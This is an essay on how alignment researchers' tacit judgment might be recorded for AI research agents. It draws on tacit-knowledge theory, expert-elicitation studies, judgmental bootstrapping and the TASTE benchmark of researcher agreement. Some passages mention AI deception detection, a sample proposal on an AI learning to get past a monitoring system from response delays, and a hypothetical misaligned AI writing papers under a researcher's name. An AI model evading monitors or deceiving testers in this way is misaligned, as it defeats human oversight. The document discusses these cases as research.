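# Writing down alignment researchers' judgment for AI research agents

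## What research agents do now, and which decisions people still make

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and to detect when they do not. It covers how to train a model towards a wanted behaviour, supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor, and tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. People did nearly all of this work until research agents took over a growing share of it during 2025 and 2026. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps with little human input.

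People still make most of the decisions about which problems are worth the effort, which lines of work to abandon and when a finding is solid enough to act on. The ability to make these decisions well is called research judgment, or research taste, and it exists mostly in the minds of a fairly small number of experienced researchers. The practical question is whether these researchers can record their judgment in advance, and whether agents given the record would act on it.

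### The research cycle

A research agent works in a loop of five steps. For example, an agent might study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agent first reads the problem statement, some papers, the code it has to work with, and the notes from earlier attempts. It then proposes a hypothesis, such as that the stronger model learns better if it ignores the answers the weaker model was least confident about. Next, it tests the hypothesis by writing code, training a model and fixing whatever breaks. It then scores the outcome. Finally, it records what it tried and what happened in a log that it or other agents will read at the start of the next pass.

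*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a small version of this loop. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the starting speed on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times the starting speed. This is engineering rather than alignment, and Anthropic fixed both the goal and the measure beforehand, but the results show how fast agents have improved at running the loop once somebody else has set it up.

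### Tasks with and without an automatic score

How far an agent can get alone depends heavily on the scoring step. An outcome-gradable task is a research task whose result a program can score. Supervision of a strong model by a weak one is an alignment example, because researchers have found a number for it. Let *f*, the floor, be the weak supervisor's own score on some set of questions. Let *c*, the ceiling, be the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *s* its score after training with only the weak model's supervision. Then

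$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{s - f}{c - f}$$

If the floor is 60, the ceiling is 80 and a method scores 75, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. An agent can repeat the loop hundreds of times and keep whatever raises this number. Claude agents did so in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. They designed every test themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the rubric, the list of criteria for grading the work. So an outcome-gradable task still depends on human judgment, because someone had to decide before the agents started that the gap was worth closing and that this number was a fair measure of it.

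A hard-to-verify task has no automatic score, so people or other models have to judge the result. One example from alignment is detecting deception, which depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026, *TASTE*). The same false answer could be a lie or a mistake. Researchers can train a model to lie and count how often a detector catches it, but a detector that catches these planted lies may not catch a lie that nobody planted. Baig and colleagues also mention forecasting the risks of future AI systems, which can't yet be checked because those systems don't exist.

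A lot of work falls in between. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) names five properties that determine how quickly AI takes over a research task: how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much relevant training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. Africa uses these to derive four kinds of alignment work, listed here from easiest to hardest to hand over. The first is specified execution, such as training a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features) on a given layer with given settings. The second is open-ended technical work, such as working out what one of those features represents. The third is formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to test. The fourth is strategic judgment, such as deciding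 whether a whole direction is worth pursuing.

In March 2026, Africa expected that, for most alignment tasks, the execution of specified work would be almost fully automated within six to twelve months, but that alignment-specific judgment would not be substantially automated within eighteen months. Benchmark results support the first forecast. There is much less evidence for the second. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and relies on the views of people at the laboratories.

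### The three parts of research judgment

Research judgment is the ability to tell which problems and results matter, which directions will fail and what evidence is enough. Anthropic lists nearly the same abilities as things people still do better than Claude. In practice, this judgment consists of particular decisions, though a general description can make it sound like temperament. Alignment research has an example of a decision for each of these abilities.

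Suppose an agent working on weak-to-strong supervision finds a training method that recovers almost the whole gap on small models. The research lead has to decide whether the result matters. A trial on a production-scale model uses a great deal of compute (processing capacity), and the gain may come from a quirk of the small models or their data. Anthropic's April result, for example, did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Even a high recovered share is therefore not enough for the lead to decide whether to run the large trial, ask for a smaller check first, or set the method aside.

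The second part is judging what is a dead end. A good example is debate, a method of supervision in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that the judge can recognise the better argument without being able to produce it. Africa reports that work on debate at Google DeepMind went slowly, even with a very strong team and access to automation. The team ran into problems that were hard to foresee: juries were too correlated, there were too few benchmarks and datasets to improve against, and the reward signal for training was sparse and flawed. Deciding whether to fund another six months of such work is hard, because slow progress looks much the same whether a direction is hopeless or sound but difficult, and an agent can always find one more variation to try.

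The third decision is whether a laboratory can rely on a deception test when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a team's test separates honest answers from deceptive ones in 95 of 100 trial cases. Two reviewers could accept that result and still disagree about how much it shows. One might insist on trying the test on deceptive cases that the team did not construct. The other might want proof that the test responds to the model's intentions and not to a surface feature such as answer length. Africa puts questions of this kind under formalisation. One is how to define deceptive alignment (roughly, good behaviour from a model that has other aims) precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing. Another is what evidence would suffice in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

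### How much of the work agents do in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. It runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI identifies the problem itself and works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work had reached at least the collaborative level. None of the measured work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

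Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records such as Slack messages. "Leads" is weaker than it sounds, since at AL4 a person still writes the prompt and so picks the task. The 26% also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, of which alignment is a small part. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion that AI drove. Both shares err on the low side, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, because Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work. These accounts include no figure like the 26% for alignment research alone.

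The widest evidence on who sets research agendas comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories, covering February and March 2026. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), a study of how well agents choose among their own experiments, reports that METR found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development at the start of that period, so the finding describes a stage that Anthropic, at least, has since passed.

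For a later assessment of Anthropic alone, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that people remain in control of the research and AI serves mostly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the underlying index measures tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement. This is a serious limit for alignment, where much of the work has no automatic score. Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence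 that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Research agents may be taking over small judgments sooner than large ones. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the figures show progress between models, not how models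 compare with people. They also cover only the next hour of an investigation that a person had already chosen to start.

### Why expert attention runs short

When agents speed up one part of a job, the parts that people still do come to govern the pace. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If agents make a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

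$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/k}$$

If a ten-day project consists of eight days of running experiments and two days of deciding what to do, agents that run experiments ten times faster make the project about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times faster, because the two days of deciding remain. Anthropic has already encountered this effect in software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing more of the code.

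A workplace study that Anthropic published in the autumn also suggests that human attention is in short supply. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and those agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Some of that waiting may be sessions that people left open overnight, so the figure probably overstates the shortage. But the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention," according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*.

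Alignment research is more exposed to this than ordinary software work. Tests catch some failures in code before a person looks at it, but a new argument about deception has to go to somebody who can tell whether it is any good. The number of agents can also grow much faster than the number of experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues note that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces the work of reducing its risks. A laboratory could then move thousands of agents onto alignment in days. To take an invented but modest example, if 3,000 agents each produced one result a day, and each result took an expert half an hour to read, the reading would fill the working day of nearly 190 experts. A poor choice of direction would also waste far more labour than before.

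Africa concludes that the value of senior researchers with good judgment rises steeply as execution gets easier, and that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity. Experts could also write down their judgment once, in a form that many agents can use. There are four main forms. A direction document sets out which problems agents should work on and why, what has already failed, and what would count as success. A direction document on debate, for example, would describe the problem with correlated juries. A worked critique is an expert's written assessment of a particular piece of research, with the reasons for each objection, such as a reviewer's full case against the deception test. An annotated example is a past proposal or result with an expert's verdict and comments, such as an old small-model finding with a note on why it did not deserve a large trial. Preference data are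 records of which of two or more items an expert judged better. There are usually many such records, often with no reasons given.

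## Tacit knowledge, and how it is drawn out of experts

Direction documents, worked critiques and the comments on annotated examples require experts to put their judgment into words, whereas preference data require only choices. The difference matters because people often cannot explain how they do things they are good at. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is recognizing faces. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do it.

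Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but has not stated, or cannot fully state. Experts who just haven't stated something need a reason and a little time to write it down, but if they cannot state it, it has to be elicited by asking them, recording them or inferring it from their decisions.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. He came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying how scientists learned to build a new gas laser. He compared this process to learning a language rather than gathering separate bits of information.

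Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can make explicit, at least a bit at a time, but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or it may not occur to them that the listener needs to know it. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences". For example, a laser builder might always keep one wire short and never mention it, because he has never thought that anyone would do otherwise.

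Somatic tacit knowledge depends on a person's body and brain. Chicago Reference, describing Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, gives the example of balancing on a bicycle. The rider cannot explain how to balance, but Collins thinks science could in principle explain it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit with current knowledge, though he doesn't rule out that some genius will find one.

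A learner cannot easily tell the three kinds apart, because they usually occur together and learning any of them requires contact with someone who has the knowledge. People can therefore easily assume that something can't be put into words when nobody has asked about it. Much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge turned out to be relational.

Collins's scheme fits the three decisions described earlier fairly well, though he did not write about alignment. The research lead who decides whether a small-model result deserves a large trial relies mostly on relational knowledge. She remembers which earlier gains disappeared in larger models, what the failed trials cost, and which datasets make a method look better than it is. Some of this may be a trade secret, but she could write it down in an afternoon. A smaller part of what she relies on is closer to somatic knowledge. After years of reading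 training curves, she may feel that one looks wrong before she can say why.

Much of what the Google DeepMind team learned about debate is relational too. Africa has summarized the main problems in a few lines, and the team could presumably add pages of detail. The sense that a stalled project will stay stalled is harder to pass on. Researchers seem to learn it by living through several such projects, much as a cyclist learns to balance by riding.

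The deception test is the hardest of these cases to write down. Whether 95 correct verdicts out of 100 are enough for a release decision is a question like the baker's. It depends on what other researchers would currently accept, which earlier tests proved unreliable, and how much risk people are willing to take. A reviewer can write down this year's standard, but an agent with only that document will not know how the standard should change when somebody discovers a new way for a model to fool its testers.

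Anyone willing to make the effort could write down the history behind all three decisions: what people tried, what failed and what the consequences were. Researchers' sense that a curve is doubtful or a project is doomed would have to be drawn out by some method other than asking them. People who are still part of the field would have to keep revising the standard of evidence.

### The case against codification

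The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts stop using rules, which is a deeper problem than forgetting to mention them. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill. A beginner applies rules that hold in any context, such as a learner driver's rule to change gear at a certain speed. With experience the driver starts to recognise whole situations, and eventually changes gear when the moment is right without following a rule, even unconsciously. On this account, experts who are pressed for a rule go back to the ones that beginners learn.

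If Dreyfus is right, a senior researcher's list of principles (check the baseline, try the simplest method first) records what she tells new students, but she makes her own choices by seeing how the present case resembles ones she has met before. This is a good argument against a direction document made up only of rules. It is a weaker argument against annotated examples, because a language model, unlike the programs Dreyfus was criticising, can also work from cases.

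Those programs were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. They stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if the patient has this symptom and this laboratory result, suspect that infection." An engineer interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on some cases and came back with questions about the failures. The interviewing took so long that builders called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) describes two difficulties that still affect methods of this kind: experts struggle to put their reasoning into words, and someone then has to analyse and organise what they do say. Language models can now sort an interview transcript in minutes, but they can only work with what the expert said.

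### How much experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods that psychologists developed to draw out experts' tacit knowledge. The interviewer walks an expert through a specific task and asks at each step what the expert did, what prompted it and what the alternatives were. Medical researchers have used these interviews to measure how much experts leave out when nobody prompts them.

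*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach a procedure. The researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and interviewed three other surgeons to draw up a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the filmed experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge steps, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action in only 13% of cases. When interviewed, the same experts described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% once the interviewer used prompting techniques.

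Good questions therefore recovered a fifth of the procedure, but a third was still missing. The true gap may be larger, because the reference list also came from interviews and would omit any step that no surgeon could state. These figures come from only three people, though, and the list had only five decision steps.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found much the same for another emergency procedure, placing a shunt in a leg artery. Surgeons who described it from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The description from a cognitive task analysis interview was about 70% more complete and accurate, but the researchers interviewed only one surgeon this way, chosen at random.

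Filling the gaps seems to help learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching that drew on these interviews had an effect size of 0.871, meaning that the average learner would score almost nine tenths of a standard deviation above the comparison group's average. A laboratory that wants a direction document would probably do better to interview the research lead about particular past decisions than to ask the lead to write one alone.

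Surgeons at least describe a procedure with a fairly fixed order. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied a task much closer to research judgment. Psychology researchers with varying amounts of expertise designed simulated experiments, analysed the data and explained how they were solving the problem. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccuracies were more frequent when the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the situation.

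A wrong reason is worse than a missing one for an agent that has to act on the record. The agent may notice a gap in a direction document and ask about it, but a wrong reason looks just like a right one. Suppose a lead abandoned a method because it resembled an earlier failure, but wrote that it was too expensive. Agents will go back to the method as soon as compute gets cheaper. One safeguard is to compare experts' stated reasons with their actual decisions.

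### Inferring judgment from decisions

Psychologists have also worked from experts' decisions, fitting simple equations to them and then using the equations in place of the experts, a technique called judgmental bootstrapping. The idea goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using such equations to analyse how judges rate corn.

Suppose an expert rates a set of cases, each described by *K* numbers, or cues. The linear model of the expert is

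$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_Kx_K$$

where the *x*'s are the cues and regression chooses the weights, the *b*'s, so that $\hat{y}$ comes as close as possible to the expert's own ratings. The calculation makes no use of what actually happened in each case.

As an invented example, suppose the research lead rates eight small-model results from 0 to 10 on how much they deserve a large trial. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the gain also appears on a second dataset and 0 if it does not, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the comparison used a strong baseline. There are two results of each type. She gives 1 and 3 to the pair with neither feature, 3 and 5 to the pair with only a strong baseline, 5 and 7 to the pair with only a second dataset, and 7 and 9 to the pair with both. Regression then gives

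$$\hat{y} = 2 + 4x_1 + 2x_2$$

She gives a second dataset twice as much weight as a strong baseline, though she may never have told anyone this or even known it. The equation also gives both results in a pair the same score, while her own scores for them differed by two points. The equation improves on her judgment if she gave the lower score only because she was tired, but it loses some of her knowledge if she gave the higher score because she had noticed something real that neither cue records.

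Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when the improvement outweighs the loss. Measure the accuracy of the judge and of the model by how well each correlates with the truth. The model's advantage is then

$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well a linear equation can predict the truth, $R_s$ is how well a linear equation predicts the judge, and *G* is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. *C* is the correlation between what the equations leave unexplained in the truth and in the judgments. The term before the minus sign is the gain from making the judge consistent, and the term after it is the loss of any sound judgment that a linear equation cannot express.

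Goldberg tried this on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For the typical clinician, consistency gained about 0.07 and the lost judgment cost about 0.05, which left the model slightly ahead. The correlations with the actual diagnosis were:

| | Clinician | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
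| Average of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the models beat 26 of the 29 clinicians. They were generally ahead even when Goldberg built them on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones. But the gain is modest, and averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians did better than modelling a typical one. Like modelling, averaging removes random error, so a laboratory with several experts could get much of the benefit by polling them.

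Dawes describes a similar result from a study of students' grades at the University of Illinois, in which the linear model of each judge predicted better than the judge did. He knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers had to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, most of the models outperformed their officers.

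It is less clear that these equations capture an expert's judgment. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that linear models with random weights also outperformed real judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. If almost any weights with the right signs work, the success of bootstrapping is weak evidence of how a particular expert weighs the cues. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the same clinicians' ratings, reports that models that account for the scatter of scores within a patient's profile fit the ratings better than the linear model. The clinicians were apparently responding to patterns that Goldberg's equation could not represent.

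Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they observe. In a study he cites of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features did.

This is awkward for research judgment, where the difficult part is choosing what to look at. Goldberg's clinicians started with 11 scores for every patient, but a research lead has no agreed set of scores for a proposal. In the deception case, nobody can later look up the correct answer either. A sensible compromise would be to ask experts which features they attend to and infer from their decisions how much each one counts. Models trained on preference data can also pick up features that nobody has named.

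### Explaining experts from what they do

A regression produces weights, but an agent or a new colleague may need advice in words. Cho and colleagues tested whether a language model can derive such advice from experts' behaviour. They used conversations between mathematics tutors and pupils in the first five grades of school, each ending in a pupil's mistake. For every mistake they had the novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and had condensed the tutors' reasoning into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

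Cho and colleagues showed 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract how the expert teachers think. Its eight steps of advice included acknowledging the pupil's effort and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, it also wrote advice without seeing any conversations.

GPT-4o then used each set of advice to respond to 122 mistakes it had not seen, and graded the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Responses based on the advice from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' own framework, and 0.28 points higher than those based on advice that GPT-4o had written without conversations.

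The other experiment used 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. Each replied to five mistakes, and Cho and colleagues compared the scores of these replies with the score of the expert's reply to the same mistake. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the experts' framework they scored 0.43 below, and with the advice from the conversations they scored 0.09 above, which was not a statistically significant difference. So the guidance improved the novices' replies, at least during a short online session.

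Compared with the experts' framework, though, the novices' clear gain was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. This may be because the framework mentions encouraging and motivating the pupil only as items in long menus of options, with no indication of when to choose them, while GPT-4o's advice has separate steps for effort and encouragement. In Collins's terms this looks like relational knowledge, since any of the tutors could have said "praise the attempt first" if someone had asked. The other seven steps are just as easy to put into words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recover what experts forget to mention, but much weaker evidence that it can recover what they are unable to say.

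Cho and colleagues also tried two sets of general teaching tips from university websites. Overall scores did not differ significantly from those for the conversation-based advice, but the conversation-based advice produced more useful answers, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so observing experts in the subject added something to general good practice. This result is more encouraging for research judgment, because usefulness is the quality that matters for research. However, eight experienced tutors who marked a sample agreed with GPT-4o less closely on usefulness (a rank correlation of 0.54) than on caring (0.79).

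How well the method works also depends on the model. With Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, the experts' framework worked better than everything the model extracted. Current models are far stronger, so capability is unlikely to be the obstacle in alignment, but a shortage of decisions to learn from may be. Hundreds of tutoring exchanges exist with an expert's answer attached, each short enough to fit on one screen, but a laboratory may abandon only a few research directions a year, each after months of discussion that nobody wrote down.

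### Recording researchers at work

Under a 2023 proposal, alignment researchers would record more of their work so that future models could learn from it. A ten-page paper may come out of years of thought, and a model given only the paper learns little about that thinking. Researchers would therefore save the version histories of their documents and code, their messages, and recordings of their meetings and screens, and would occasionally explain what they were doing as they worked. A model could, for example, learn to predict from a half-finished draft what the author would delete or add next.

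Version histories take almost no extra effort to collect, because word processors already keep them. Commentary takes more. One researcher who had filmed himself working on a toy problem estimated that narrating an hour's ordinary work would make it take 10 to 20% longer. Recordings could also leak unpublished results or private conversations, and researchers might feel pressed to accept unwelcome surveillance. The proposal therefore suggested that taking part be voluntary and that researchers might keep their own recordings. Feldon's results raise a further doubt about commentary, since researchers who explain their thinking as they work may explain it wrongly. Version histories avoid this problem because they record what researchers did.

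In a related online discussion, one commenter pointed out that Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, had learned from about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of worked material, whereas all the alignment research at the time came to roughly 100 million tokens, and only a small part of it was clear and correct solutions. This is a strong objection to training a model from such records alone. It matters less if a capable model only has to read the records and extract advice, as GPT-4o did from 320 conversations.

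The worry about misuse was that tools built for alignment would also speed up work on making AI more capable. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* describes a group that was building AI tools for alignment researchers and kept most of the project private for this reason. The group published its dataset of alignment texts, but such texts are mostly finished writing, which is insufficient according to the proposal.

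The proposal's author knew of nobody in any science who was recording their own research process to train a model. No public archive of alignment researchers' drafts and meetings appears to have followed. Weak demand may be part of the reason. *Why we're not founding a human data for alignment org* describes how two graduates interviewed alignment researchers about commissioning custom datasets and found no need that existing companies weren't already meeting. But they asked about outsourced data, not recordings of the researchers themselves.

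Since then, the work itself has started to produce records. When a researcher directs an agent, the session log records the instructions they type, the suggestions they reject and the times they redirect the work. Anthropic's comparison of next steps drew on sessions of this kind. But the logs contain experts' detours as well as their good judgment, and somebody has to label which is which for a model.

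### Simulating a researcher or measuring the bottleneck

The recording proposal touches on an older dispute about how to automate alignment research. Some researchers hoped to train a model on what good alignment researchers had written and have it produce what they would write next. Copies of the model could work much faster than the people they imitated. A system that only predicts text might also have no goals of its own, but its builders would have to make sure that it only predicted text.

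Critics doubted that predicting text would give the right answer. If someone asks the model for a paper that a leading researcher will write in 2040, the model has to extrapolate far beyond its data. It might also predict, perhaps correctly, that by then a misaligned AI will be producing papers under the researcher's name. The user wants the paper that the researcher would write in a world without such an AI, but a model that predicts text from the actual world does not supply it.

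One of the critics suggested studying how research gets done, finding a step that slows it down, understanding that step well enough to make it explicit, and only then automating it. He gave the example of the thermometer, which is useful because somebody discovered that a single number predicts what will happen when two objects touch. A machine that imitated a person touching an object and reporting that it felt "quite hot" would also automate an observation, but it would not be much use. For debate, the equivalent of the thermometer might be a reliable measure of how strongly jurors' errors are correlated. Agents could then try hundreds of jury designs without relying on anyone's sense of which ones were promising.

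There is now some evidence that imitation can work better than the critics expected, at least for scholars whose published work contains most of their reasoning. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) built versions of two humanities scholars by turning their publications alone into skill files for a language model. Three senior academics assessed the results. In all the surviving reports on peer review and student supervision, they judged the work to be up to standard, and the two versions differed in ways that matched the scholars' known strengths. But Deng and Liu claim only an existence proof, from two scholars in one subfield. A version could also get high marks for quality and still reach verdicts that the scholar would reject. Neither version had to decide which experiment to run next, which is where an alignment researcher's judgment differs most from what appears in print.

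In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. He suggests doing a great deal of this work first and using it to help automate the conceptual research that neither can check. His plan would still need records of good research, since he lists creating the necessary data among the things that have to go right.

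Where a measure exists, as for weak-to-strong supervision, it is better than a record of someone's judgment, because agents can test themselves against it repeatedly and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But building a measure concentrates human judgment in one early decision. No one has yet found a measure for the deception test, so agents will have to rely on what experts say and do. If the standard of evidence is collective knowledge, recording it also depends on alignment researchers sharing a standard.

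## How far alignment researchers agree, and how well models predict them

Alignment researchers can write down a shared judgment only if their judgments agree. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two judges prefer the same item, and guessing between two items gives 50%. If two researchers compare the same pairs of proposals and agree no more often than that, a document that one of them writes will misdirect agents working for the other.

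The most direct evidence comes from TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), a benchmark that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026. To test whether models can predict which research proposals experienced researchers prefer, they first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with one another.

### How the researchers scored proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted it. After adding some questions of their own and discarding weak ones, the team had 45. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, mostly by models, cut each set to three. One of the resulting 135 proposals is to study whether an AI that is trying to get past a monitoring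 system learns anything useful from working inside it, for example from delays in the responses.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also recorded weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. The four researchers on each question then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, after which each researcher revised their own scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

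The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people who could not have influenced them. A high agreement rate between discussion partners might have shown only that one had persuaded the other.

### Agreement before and after discussion

| Preferences checked against the other pair | Agreement | Comparisons |
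|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 328 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 285 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 70 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 58 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

The first five rows cover proposals written for the same question. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of 328 comparisons, which is too close to the 50% expected by chance to tell apart from it. Agreement may have been low partly because filtering had already removed most of the bad proposals, leaving ones of similar quality. Of the researchers' 1,071 overall scores, 776 were a 2 or a 3 and only 20 were a 5. But a research lead with a list of plausible projects has to make the same kind of choice.

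Baig and colleagues present the rise from 53% to 68% as the combined effect of discussion and filtering for confidence. The table suggests that the filter contributed more. Discussion alone lowered agreement slightly, from 53% to 49%, because weak- and medium-confidence preferences matched the other pair less often afterwards. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence preferences, from 59% to 68%, and with so few comparisons this could easily be luck. The researcher who supplied about half of the 58 comparisons went from 59% on all solo preferences to only 62% on the strong ones after discussion. Perhaps discussion helped some researchers recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

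The 83% is shakier still. A result like that on 18 comparisons is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

To get a benchmark of useful size, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. They kept a pair if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. The higher-scoring proposal became the correct answer, or gold label. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

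Often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals. Suppose one researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. Baig and colleagues drew one score for A and one for B at random from people who had not discussed that proposal with the researcher, and checked whether A's was higher. Seven pairs of proposals produced only ties, and on the other 85 the agreement was 77%. This method probably understates agreement a little, because some people score more harshly than others. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, which matches the figure for the 18 comparisons only by coincidence.

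Other features of the data suggest that 77% is too high. Without the four most repeated proposals, 52 pairs remain and agreement falls to about 70%. Baig and colleagues also used the same ratings to check that the filters raised agreement and to estimate the final figure, so a new group of researchers might agree less often. Two people supplied 65 of the 92 gold labels, and four of the ten supplied none, so the benchmark consists mainly of two researchers' confident opinions, which their colleagues share about three-quarters of the time.

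None of the ten was a senior figure in the field. Researchers who have watched many projects fail might agree more because they have learned from some of the same failures, or less because they have committed themselves to rival approaches, and the TASTE data is not enough to tell which.

### Structured discussion

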